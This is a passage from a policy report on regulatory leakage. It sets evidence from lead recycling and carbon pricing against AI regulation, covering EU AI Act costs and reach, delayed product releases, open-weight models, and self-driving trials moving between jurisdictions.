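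Tanaka and colleagues then compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points in the nearer group relative to the farther one, from a starting level of 9.5 percent. The whole increase came from births in Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve people outside the social security system. In those hospitals, the relative rise was 4.8 points, from a starting level of 12.8 percent. Births in private and other public hospitals showed no clear effect.

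Nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City during those years, so the link between production and birthweight depends on timing and distance. Both support the link. The increase appeared in 2009, with no upward trend before it, and the comparison is between mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. The missing measurements also make it impossible to calculate leakage, the share of the American reduction in lead pollution that reappeared in Mexico.

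Even here, most of the American industry stayed. Exports quadrupled, but from a low starting point. Five of the 15 recycling plants operating in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014, but American output of recycled lead fell by only 13 percent between those years, partly because a new plant opened in South Carolina. All the plants that had exceeded the new limit and for which there are later measurements met it by 2015.

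Tanaka and colleagues think the case may be unusual because pollution control is expensive in this industry and both the batteries and the lead are easy to ship. The first reason is less convincing than the second, because the estimate they cite puts the total cost of meeting the new limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants. That is roughly $10 a tonne for about a million tonnes of lead, when lead sold for about $2,000 a tonne. Some older plants would have cost far more than the average to upgrade, but the estimate suggests that a small added cost can be enough to move work that can be done elsewhere for only slightly more.

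The law also limited where the batteries could go. The United States has not ratified the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste, and countries that have ratified it may not accept American waste without a separate agreement. The United States had export agreements only with Canada and Mexico, so Mexico was the only developing country that could legally take the batteries. The gap in rules did not last, because Mexico introduced its own limits on emissions from recycling plants in January 2015, after reports and press coverage of the danger.

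### How much of the clean-up came from moving

Shapiro and Walker found that American manufacturers' air pollution fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2008, even though their output grew substantially. Most of the fall came from making the same products with less pollution. If dirty industries had left the United States on a large scale, most of it would have come from a change in the mix of products instead. Using a model, they attribute most of the fall to stricter regulation.

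This is good evidence against the pollution haven hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about the pollution haven effect, because a few industries can leave without changing the national total much. It also covers only the years after 1990. Levinson and Taylor show that American manufacturing had already shifted towards cleaner industries between 1974 and 1994, although they can't say how much of that shift was due to pollution rules.

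Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed the research on trade, jobs, plant location and productivity. They concluded that environmental rules can cause real losses in the short run, especially in an identifiable group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. They also found that these losses are small compared with general trends in production. Losses can be small on average and still be severe in particular cases, such as battery recycling.

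### What the activities that moved had in common

The traits below were better predictors of whether an activity would move than how much harm it did or how lax the rules were in a possible destination, both of which were poor predictors. The trait with the strongest evidence comes first.

- Little money tied up in buildings. Of the three measures of mobility that Ederington and colleagues tried, this was the only one that still had a clear effect when they included all three together.
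- Materials and products that are cheap to transport. Used batteries and lead fit this description, and so does furniture to some extent. Transport costs mattered in Ederington and colleagues' data as well, but the result weakened once they allowed for the cost of buildings.
- Customers who are still within reach after the move. Feddersen (2013), in *Pollution Havens*, studied 49 countries and found that manufacturing output was higher in those with easy access to large markets where environmental rules were strict. On this account, Poland gains more than Peru when Germany tightens its rules, even if Polish and Peruvian rules are identical.
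- Plans that a company has not yet carried out. New plants avoided strict American counties in large numbers. Existing plants mostly stayed, but they grew more slowly.
- Capacity that already exists in the destination. Mexico had at least 11 battery recyclers before the American limit changed, so exports could start rising within months. The preference for acquisitions in dirty industries points the same way, though neither piece of evidence isolates this trait from the others.
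- A large gap in rules that looks likely to last. The American limit on lead was ten times stricter than Mexico's for about six years. Ederington and colleagues expected companies to ignore gaps that they thought would soon close, which is plausible, but their data did not let them test it directly.

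## Carbon prices and emissions moved abroad

Research on carbon dioxide comes closer to measuring leakage than the battery-recycling study could, because governments and companies count emissions by the tonne. Leakage is a ratio:

leakage = rise in emissions elsewhere because of a policy ÷ fall in emissions where the policy applies

If a carbon price cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes but adds 10 tonnes abroad, leakage is 10 percent and the world emits 90 tonnes less. At 100 percent leakage, the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above that it raises them. Leakage can also be negative, for instance when a company develops a cleaner furnace for its European plants and then installs it in its Asian ones too.

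A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it enters the air, so the ratio gives the fraction of the benefit lost. The ratio would also suit AI harms that add up across borders, such as online fraud, but it is a poor measure of weakest-link risks such as engineered pathogens.

A company can move emissions abroad by running its foreign plants harder and its home plants less, by building its next plant abroad, or by buying steel for its home factory from a foreign supplier instead of a local one. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), describes how emissions can also move without anyone trying to escape a rule. When regulated countries burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more.

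### Emissions inside multinational companies

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, caps emissions from power stations and large industrial plants, which produce about 40 percent of the EU's greenhouse gases. Each plant must hand over one allowance for every tonne it emits, and trade in allowances sets the carbon price. Plants below certain size thresholds are exempt, so researchers can compare regulated companies with unregulated ones in the same industry.

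Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, compared multinationals that owned plants regulated under Europe's carbon market with multinationals that did not. Multinationals already operate abroad, so they should find it easier than domestic companies to shift production. The study covered 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, of which 261 owned regulated plants, and used regional emissions that companies reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit. If the carbon market had pushed emissions out of Europe, Europe's share of emissions should have fallen at the regulated multinationals relative to the others. It did not, even in the industries the European Commission considered most exposed.

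A result like this can mean that there was no effect or that the data were too noisy to show one. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore calculated the most leakage consistent with their data, which was about 14 percent of the regulated companies' emissions cuts in Europe. The companies had cut their European emissions by about 9 percent.

The study could not detect production lost to rival companies, and it covered large firms that had chosen to report. Their figures for Europe closely match independently verified ones, but their figures for other regions had no such check.

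The study also includes a model of why a carbon price might not raise a company's emissions abroad. The price makes the company's foreign plants relatively cheaper to run, which shifts production towards them. But it also raises the company's overall costs, so the company charges more, sells less and needs less output from all its plants. For small changes,

percentage change in foreign emissions ≈ (γ − η) × percentage rise in cost per unit

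Here γ (gamma) measures how easily the company can replace European production with foreign production, and η (eta) measures how sharply customers cut back when the price rises. If γ is 2.25 and η is 2, a 4 percent rise in costs increases foreign emissions by 1 percent. If γ is 1, perhaps because the foreign plants make different products, the same rise in costs reduces foreign emissions by 4 percent.

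### Subsidiaries in Africa

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, did find leakage. They traced 4,519 African subsidiaries of 776 multinationals from 2010 to 2019. They calculated the average carbon price each parent faced in Europe, using the locations of its European assets and what each country charged through the trading system and national carbon taxes. When a parent's carbon price rose by one standard deviation, or about €7 a tonne, emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by 2.4 to 3.2 percent. The parents' buildings and equipment in Europe shrank by about 3 percent, while their worldwide total did not clearly change.

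Nobody measured the African plants' own emissions. Känzig and colleagues relied on a database that divides the world into squares about 11 kilometres wide. The database distributes each country's estimated emissions among the squares using maps of population, roads and firms. A square can cover much of a city, and its emissions figure partly reflects how fast the whole country is growing.

When Känzig and colleagues compared only subsidiaries in the same African country in the same year, the effect dropped to about 0.9 percent. It was still statistically significant, but much of the larger estimate may have come from differences in growth between African countries. They also compared French-owned subsidiaries with German-owned ones after France introduced a carbon tax in 2014. Limiting that comparison to the same country and year halved the effect from 2.6 to 1.3 percent, which is too small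 to distinguish reliably from zero.

### Why the two studies differ

The type of carbon price explains part of the disagreement. When Känzig and colleagues used only the trading system's prices, the effect disappeared. When they used only national carbon taxes, it was 2.6 percent. So neither study detected emissions moving abroad because of the trading system. Känzig and colleagues' test of that system is weak, though, because its price is the same across Europe, so companies' exposure to it differs little. By contrast, national carbon tax rates in 2019 ranged from almost nothing in Poland to €112 a tonne in Sweden.

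The level of the carbon price is a less convincing explanation. The French tax began at about €7 a tonne, far below the €24 that an allowance cost in 2008. But it reached €44 by 2019, and the gap between French and German subsidiaries widened over those years. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' data end in 2014, so the different study periods may also matter.

The destination matters because a rise of a few percent in a company's African emissions can be a tiny share of what it cuts in Europe. Suppose a company emits 1,000 tonnes in Europe and 50 in Africa. It cuts 90 tonnes in Europe, and its African emissions rise by 3 percent, or 1.5 tonnes. Leakage is 1.7 percent of the cut, well below the 14 percent that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could not rule out. In *Global Spillovers of Carbon Taxes*, a summary of their work, Känzig and colleagues say the leakage is unlikely to undermine Europe's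 cuts, partly because Africa emits so much less to begin with.

The two findings can therefore both be true. The African evidence is less reliable because of its method for estimating emissions, but it is a reason to doubt that leakage is exactly zero.

Känzig and colleagues also conclude that companies moved emissions to the least regulated countries. The effect was 3.8 percent in African countries with low scores on an environmental index and 1.7 percent, which was not statistically significant, in those with high scores. But the index measures how close countries are to environmental targets, and Zimbabwe and Algeria score highest, so it is a doubtful guide to which countries regulate factories most strictly.

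### Where companies put new investment

As with the Clean Air Act, a carbon price might affect new plants more than existing ones. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) models how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm will put new capacity there. Firms that used a lot of energy, or could not easily switch to cleaner fuels, had to buy more allowances and were more likely to invest outside the trading system. A 2022 working-paper version reports that the total investment diverted was small, and not enough on its own to justify the generous compensation the EU gave companies to keep them from investing elsewhere.

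*Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?* (Koch and Basse Mama, 2019) reports an average effect of −0.2 percent on German multinationals' foreign investment, with a wide margin of error. Among companies that could move easily, investment outside the EU rose by 52 percent, give or take 47 points. These companies emitted little and were not in the energy-intensive industries that the carbon market mainly targets. Koch said in Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* that high capital costs make relocation expensive for energy-intensive industries.

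This fits the cost model, in which companies that can move easily respond to even a small difference in rules. If that is what happened, the carbon market moved some investment but hardly any emissions. Regulated German companies as a whole also increased their number of affiliates outside the EU by 28 percent, give or take 24 percentage points. Koch and Basse Mama suggest that the companies may have been preparing to move more later.

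Chen and colleagues, too, found the clearest sign of leakage in investment. Their review combined the better-designed studies of what happened after carbon markets began, and found a significant effect on investment but no significant effect on international trade in goods or on emissions within companies. The investment result rests on only four studies, some of which count subsidiaries, and a new subsidiary could be a sales office rather than a factory.

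The averages also combine countries with different results. In China's regional pilot schemes, regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies, but companies under Japan's Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well.

### Switched suppliers

Studies of individual companies miss the steel or cement that a customer starts buying from abroad. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in the OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated this kind of leakage for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. Median leakage was about 3 percent, but the average was 14 percent because leakage was low in most cases and very high in a few. Leakage was highest in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

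Carbon taxes and trading systems increased imports and made them more carbon-intensive, while subsidies for clean technology and rules such as emission standards tended to make imports less carbon-intensive.

Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, estimated that leakage through trade for cement and steel plants was roughly 13 percent of the domestic emissions cuts. The switch to foreign suppliers may not last. Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, found that European imports of carbon-intensive materials from large emerging economies grew faster after carbon policy tightened, but only temporarily.

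Customers can switch suppliers quickly when the product is easy to deliver, as electricity is. A group of north-eastern American states puts a price on carbon from power stations, but their neighbours do not. Studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that electricity from gas plants just outside the group replaced some coal power inside it. One model of California's carbon market estimated leakage at 45 percent. The power lines and the outside plants already existed, so no company had to move. In this respect, an online AI service is more like electricity than cement.

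### Wider coverage and lower leakage

Economists also use models to predict leakage. Chen and colleagues could compare rates from 25 modelling studies, whose predictions ranged from −8 to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent. That average is higher than most of the measured rates. One likely reason is that many models cover the whole economy, including the effect of cheaper fuel on other countries, whereas studies of past data usually measure one channel of leakage at a time.

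Predicted leakage falls as more of the world takes part. It is about 4.7 percentage points lower for each further 10 percent of global emissions that a carbon market covers, so going from 10 to 30 percent coverage would reduce a predicted leakage rate of 27 percent to about 18 percent. Leakage also depends on which countries join. In one of the models, leakage from lost competitiveness fell from 28 percent to 3 percent when China joined the EU's effort, because China is a large market and produces many energy-intensive goods.

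These figures come from models, and part of the result follows almost automatically, because each new member leaves fewer places for emissions to go. The result is still useful because it shows that a rule can lose much less to leakage even before every country has joined.

### How strong was the policy?

Small leakage is reassuring only if the carbon price gave companies a real reason to move. Many may not have had one, because the EU gave free allowances to the industries it thought most likely to leave. A plant that closes stops receiving them, so the allowances partly pay companies to stay. Allowances were also cheap for years, with the price falling from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013.

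Suppose a steel plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, which sells for €600. If an allowance to emit one tonne costs €24, carbon costs the plant 8 percent of the selling price. At €4 an allowance, it costs 1.3 percent, and if the plant gets nine-tenths of its allowances free, it pays only 0.13 percent. Few owners would move a steelworks to save that little. Researchers would call this a weak treatment. Like a drug trial that uses too small a dose, a study of carbon costs this low can't show what higher costs would do.

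*The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* supports this caution. It covers 2013 to 2020, when the EU auctioned more allowances instead of giving them away, and finds that polluting companies did become more likely to invest in countries with lax rules.

But weak carbon pricing can't fully explain these findings. The European carbon market led the companies that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied to cut their emissions in Europe, and they still didn't measurably increase emissions elsewhere. They may have made the cheapest cuts first, at a carbon price too low to justify moving. Yet a low price evidently doesn't guarantee low leakage, since China's pilot schemes diverted investment within a few years at an average price of only about $5 a tonne.

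Europe is now making companies pay for more of their emissions. A fact sheet from the German Science Media Center (2025) says that companies receive fewer free allowances each year from 2026 and none from 2034, while a carbon charge on imports phases in. Leakage measured before 2015 is therefore a poor guide to leakage in the 2030s.

Early studies of AI rules will have the same problem. Until the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a finding that few companies have left Europe because of them will be weak evidence of what companies will do once they have to comply.

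## What ties AI to a place and what lets it move

Polluting factories mostly stayed where they were because their buildings were expensive and their products were often heavy. Software is easier to move, but it is only one part of an AI service, and some of the other parts are much harder.

### The parts of an AI service

Training, the computation that produces a model, needs a huge number of chips. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 required an investment of about €457 million, roughly 90 percent of it in hardware. A company that has already installed its chips is reluctant to move them, although it can put its next data centre elsewhere. The location of the training chips matters little for deployment, because the finished model is a file the company can copy to another continent.

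The company's legal home is the easiest part to move, since registering a new parent company is mostly paperwork. But the home government also has power over the company. US state laws may apply to a system used in Europe if its provider is headquartered in the state, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The federal government can also block a product's export. In 2026, US export controls led the developer Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an executive order that set up government review of the most advanced models before release. A company could not escape such controls just by changing its registered address, because its chips and engineers would still be in the United States.

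The computers that run a model can be far from its users. A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter to someone waiting for a chatbot's answer, but it matters when a car has to brake, so cars carry their own computers. Data protection law can also keep computing local. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) cites this case and says companies are starting to keep data and computing within each region, though it doesn't say how many.

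Researchers move readily. Euronews (2026) reports that a third of AI specialists from outside the United States move there, citing better funding, clearer careers and softer regulation. Funding may well matter most, since American venture capitalists invest $60–70 billion a year in AI, compared with $7–8 billion in the EU. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, also describes energy costs and access to computing as more immediate barriers for Europe than its rules.

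A company cannot move the people its AI system acts on. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that business customers can leave a jurisdiction more easily than consumers can. A manufacturer that uses AI to manage its workers could build its next factory outside the EU and still sell its goods in the EU, because the AI Act regulates the software, not the goods. Siegmann and Anderljung think only very high compliance costs would justify moving an existing factory.

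### Bodies and territory

A self-driving taxi company that dislikes the rules in Munich can operate in Phoenix instead, but it will then carry passengers and endanger pedestrians there. It can move a trial, as Uber did, because any suitable street will do, but it can't serve people in Munich from Phoenix. Euronews (2025) reported in September that the EU had no public driverless taxi service comparable to those in the United States, only pilots and demonstrations. Germany had authorised driverless vehicles in heavily restricted areas, such as airport grounds.

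Hospital tools are partly movable. Software in another country can analyse a scan, but the patient, the scanner and the doctor who acts on the result stay put, and the hospital's regulator can forbid the hospital to buy the software. A border gate and the agency that runs it can't move at all. The authorities that could oversee these systems are therefore in the same country as the people affected, and the greater danger is that they will choose not to act, rather than that the operator will leave.

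AI services can deliver text, images and code from anywhere. A site that makes fake nude photographs works just as well from a server 8,000 kilometres away. A government's control over such a service depends on what the operator needs from its country, such as card payments, a place in an app store or customers who care about the law. Many services can move only in part. A hiring tool can run abroad, for example, but the employer who rejects applicants based on its output has an address and a bank account where the applicants live.

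### What compliance costs

Nobody knows what the AI Act's high-risk duties will cost companies, because those duties do not apply yet. The available figures are forecasts, and many come from organisations that wanted the law to be stricter or lighter.

The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted it to be stricter. The group estimated that developers of large general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, would spend between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of their investment on compliance. The higher figure is for a model trained with 10^24 calculations, which takes €61 million to build. Its developer would spend about €824,000 on compliance, made up of five extra staff for three months (€362,500), outside testing (about €101,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). A model trained with 100 times as many calculations needs 33 times the investment but only 1.7 times the compliance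 spending.

These percentages are low partly because they are shares of a total that includes the full price of chips, which a company will use again for later models. But the smaller model's compliance bill would still be only 2 percent of the developer's wages, which the analysis puts at €41 million a year. The Future Society used a June 2023 draft of the Act and did not include the cost of complying with data protection law.

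Estimates for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 percent on top of development costs. The estimates differ partly because of quality management systems, the written procedures a company uses to check its own work, which cost roughly €330,000 to set up. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that warned about the Act's costs, included them in the center's estimate. European Commission staff left them out, saying that most AI companies already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both could be right about different companies, since a maker of medical devices probably has such a system and a start-up with five employees probably doesn't.

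The most recent figure is from a trade body, the German AI Association, which in 2025 estimated annual costs of €300,000, made up of more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The Parliament Magazine cites the estimate in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that argues the Act is backfiring. The €300,000 would be 23 percent of total costs for a company that otherwise spends €1 million a year.

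American factories, by comparison, behave as if pollution charges made up about 1 percent of their costs. If these forecasts are roughly right, the largest AI developers have no more reason to leave than a typical factory has, while small makers of high-risk tools have far more reason to.

A company can face a large rise in costs and still profit from European sales. Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists who put the average AI company's profit margin at 50 to 60 percent. If a company earns €100 and spends €50, a 17 percent rise in all its costs leaves a profit of €41.50. But many AI companies lose money, and a company that hasn't yet sold anything has no profit to cover the increase.

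### How the law follows the product

A company that left Europe but kept its European customers would save little of this cost. Article 2 of the AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that put an AI system on the EU market or into service there. It also applies to organisations based in the EU that deploy one, and to foreign companies whose system's output is used in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing about the draft, give the example of a foreign company that assesses medical risks for a European insurer. The Act would apply even if the software never ran in Europe and the insurer received only a score. The law also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, so that the authorities have someone there to deal with.

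*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU checks AI systems as products before sale, while the United States mostly acts against harmful conduct afterwards. A check before sale happens when a product enters the market, so it matters less where the maker is based.

The Act has a narrower reach than the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any organisation that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. The draft that Siegmann and Anderljung analysed also did not cover exports, so a European company could sell a system abroad that it could not sell at home. This is much as the trade model predicts when a country restricts the use of a harmful product but not its manufacture.

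Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, which will worry Google more than an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe. Enforcement may be slow even against large companies. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98 percent of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked the summaries of training data that the Act requires developers to publish. Most of the developers that had published a summary said they used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but did not say which version.

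### The Brussels effect

Sometimes a company goes further and follows a strict market's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the five conditions that Bradford thinks it needs:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and resources to enforce the rules.
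- Its lawmakers want strict rules.
- Whatever the rules apply to can't easily move out of reach.
- Making one version of the product for everyone is cheaper than making two.

Siegmann and Anderljung concentrate on the last condition. The cost of a second version depends on how early in development it has to diverge, or "fork", from the first. If a rule requires less biased training data, the company may have to train a separate model for Europe, and it will often be cheaper to sell the compliant one everywhere. If a rule only requires a label saying that the user is talking to a machine, the company can add the label in Europe alone. When Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance, Tesla reduced Autopilot's capabilities there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

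They expected the AI Act to have a worldwide effect on products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, including border control, because the effect depends on multinational companies applying the rules in other countries. Governments tend to buy such systems from suppliers close to home. iBorderCtrl, an EU trial of lie-detection software for borders, relied almost entirely on European organisations. Strict European rules for border software would therefore do little for travellers elsewhere, even if companies obeyed them fully.

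In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other states, and called this the California effect. Josephson thinks California could do the same for AI, and puts the likelihood at about 80 percent both for rules on personal data used in training and for rules modelled on the EU's, but at only about 20 percent for rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation. The last estimate is low partly because a company could sell California an earlier copy of the model, saved before it crossed the threshold. These percentages are one researcher's judgement. The reasoning about saved copies is more useful, because it shows how a rule's design can make a second version cheap to produce.

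### Products left out of Europe

Companies can also keep a product out of a market with strict rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, provides the best count. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

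GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only late in the period. The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, so the gap between the two suggests that enforcement matters as well as the text of the law. GovAI points to EU regulators' more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied.

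The researchers inferred these causes from public sources, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit its product wasn't ready. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point. The count also can't measure how strong the Brussels effect is. The other 89 percent of releases reached Europe without a recorded delay, but companies could have changed those models for everyone, for Europe alone or not at all.

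Well-known products followed the same pattern. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and UK in January 2025, weeks after its launch elsewhere. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that it brought its WhatsApp and Instagram chatbots to the EU 18 months after launching them in the United States.

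In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would be available in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to give rivals equal access to their platforms (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, 2026). It argued that other companies' assistants would be able to read messages and make purchases without enough protection, and proposed to phase in a safer form of access over 18 months. The Commission replied that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The two sides were still giving different accounts in August (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

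Apple complained that the law would make its product less safe, so this is not a simple case of a risky product avoiding safety rules. It does show how finely a company can divide a market, even between two devices on the same desk. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that this competition law might affect large companies' AI products in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also doubted that much of the competition law would change products elsewhere, and so far they look right on both points.

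None of these companies moved because of the rules. OpenAI's chief executive warned in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if regulation went too far, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. GovAI found that no model publicly released by OpenAI or the other three companies in the first five months of 2026 was late or missing in the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that regulators had clarified the rules and companies had become better at complying. All four companies are American, though, so they could leave Europe out of a release much more easily than a developer in Paris with mostly European customers could.

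Withholding a product from a market does not increase its use elsewhere, so it causes no leakage in the strict sense. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) notes that organisations may decide not to develop a system if it would fall into the AI Act's high-risk category. A count of late releases would miss such systems because they never reach any market.

### Published models

A company that runs its own model can block a country, close an account or turn off a feature, and a regulator can order it to do so. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained parameters. Someone who downloads them doesn't need to pay for training, hire researchers or register a company, and can run the model on their own machines or rented ones in a country that enforces no rules. If the output is text or images, the people it affects can be anywhere.

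Llama 4 was an open-weight model, so Meta's decision to exclude Europe could not keep the model out completely. A copy downloaded in Toronto works just as well in Berlin. Such an exclusion mainly restrains companies that worry about lawsuits.

Withdrawing a published model is harder still. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that some governments have treated Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure, and warns that China could restrict later models. But China could not recall the copies people already have, and an older model may be good enough for someone who wants to commit fraud.

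Regulators therefore have to act before developers publish a model's weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers of open-weight models can hardly monitor misuse after release. The code instead calls for them to build in safeguards beforehand and warn businesses that use their models about the risks. This can work only if the developer cooperates, and even then an operator with its own copy can retrain the model to remove the safeguards.

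Open-weight models still need hardware. Small ones run on a laptop, but the largest need racks of expensive chips that are harder to hide and that cloud companies can refuse to rent out. Publishing a model's weights also matters much less when the system acts on people's bodies or physical territory. A hospital that diagnoses patients with a downloaded model still answers to its country's health authorities.

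## AI companies and trials that moved

The clearest case of a company taking a risky AI trial to a place with weaker oversight is Uber, which moved its self-driving test cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations. Fortune (2016) reported Uber's argument that it didn't need California's testing permit because every car had a safety driver and so didn't fit the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. Permit holders had to report crashes and the times a driver took over from the software, and the state published those reports. The application fee was $150, so cost can't explain Uber's refusal to get a permit.

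Somerville and Sage reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (2016) that Arizona required no special permit for self-driving cars. In 2015, Uber had begun a partnership with the University of Arizona on optics for mapping and safety, and the governor had signed an order allowing tests on the state's roads. This history helps explain why Uber chose Arizona, but not why the cars left California the day after the revocation.

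Uber soon applied for the California permit and received it in March 2017, although Arizona remained a major test site. On 18 March 2018 one of its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its programme there that May.

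A California permit might not have saved Herzberg, because the state did not check how well a company's software recognised pedestrians before allowing tests with a safety driver. California's published reports on how often drivers had to intervene might have helped. Arizona did not require Uber to publish that figure, but days after the crash The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between interventions there. Waymo, Google's sister company, had reported about 5,600 miles in California.

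Twenty other companies, including Tesla and Google, were following California's testing rules when Uber left (Etehad, 2016, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*). So one company in 21 moved its cars out of the state, and it returned within three months.

### Robotaxis in California and Texas

Waymo has concentrated its robotaxis in California, even though Texas has had looser rules. California requires permits from two agencies before a company can charge passengers for driverless rides. Texas required no permit until 2026, and a 2017 state law stopped its cities from imposing their own rules. In November 2025, Waymo had roughly 2,500 robotaxis, with about 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles and 200 in Austin. Its headquarters are near San Francisco, and both Californian markets are large and rich, which evidently mattered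 more to the company than the difference in rules.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In California, where it lacked the permits for driverless rides, it used human drivers. The difference in rules probably influenced Tesla's choice of Texas, but the company also has its headquarters and a large factory in Austin, so it might have started there anyway. This was sorting, meaning a choice of where to start, because Tesla had no driverless service in California to move.

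The governor of Texas signed a permit law at about the same time. Engadget's *Texas will require permits for self-driving cars starting in September* pointed out that the law might not cover Tesla's rides because they were accompanied. Uber had made much the same argument about its safety drivers in 2016.

The Texas law took effect in September 2025, but commercial operators did not need authorisation until 28 May 2026 (Texas DMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). Among other requirements, each vehicle must have a recording device and be able to reach a safe state if the system fails (FOX 26 Houston, *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*, 2026). The state has also opened a public complaint process for serious safety concerns (Texas DMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

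Operators did not rush to leave Texas. By late February 2026, 16 companies, including Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, had given the state plans for how police and firefighters should deal with their vehicles, according to Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But this is a weak test of whether permits drive companies away, because the new rules require little. EVMagz, a trade site, reports that Tesla was authorised on the first day by certifying its own compliance. The gap between the two states has narrowed, much as the gap in lead limits did when Mexico tightened its rules on battery recyclers.

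A strict state's decision can also affect trials in laxer ones. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company halted driverless operations across the country, including in Texas and Arizona. When it resumed testing in 2024, it favoured laxer states, starting in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people at the wheel. Restarting there did not repair the damage to its reputation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

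### Chinese companies and American bans

American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls depend on where the chips are sent, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers there to build a model that it could then bring home.

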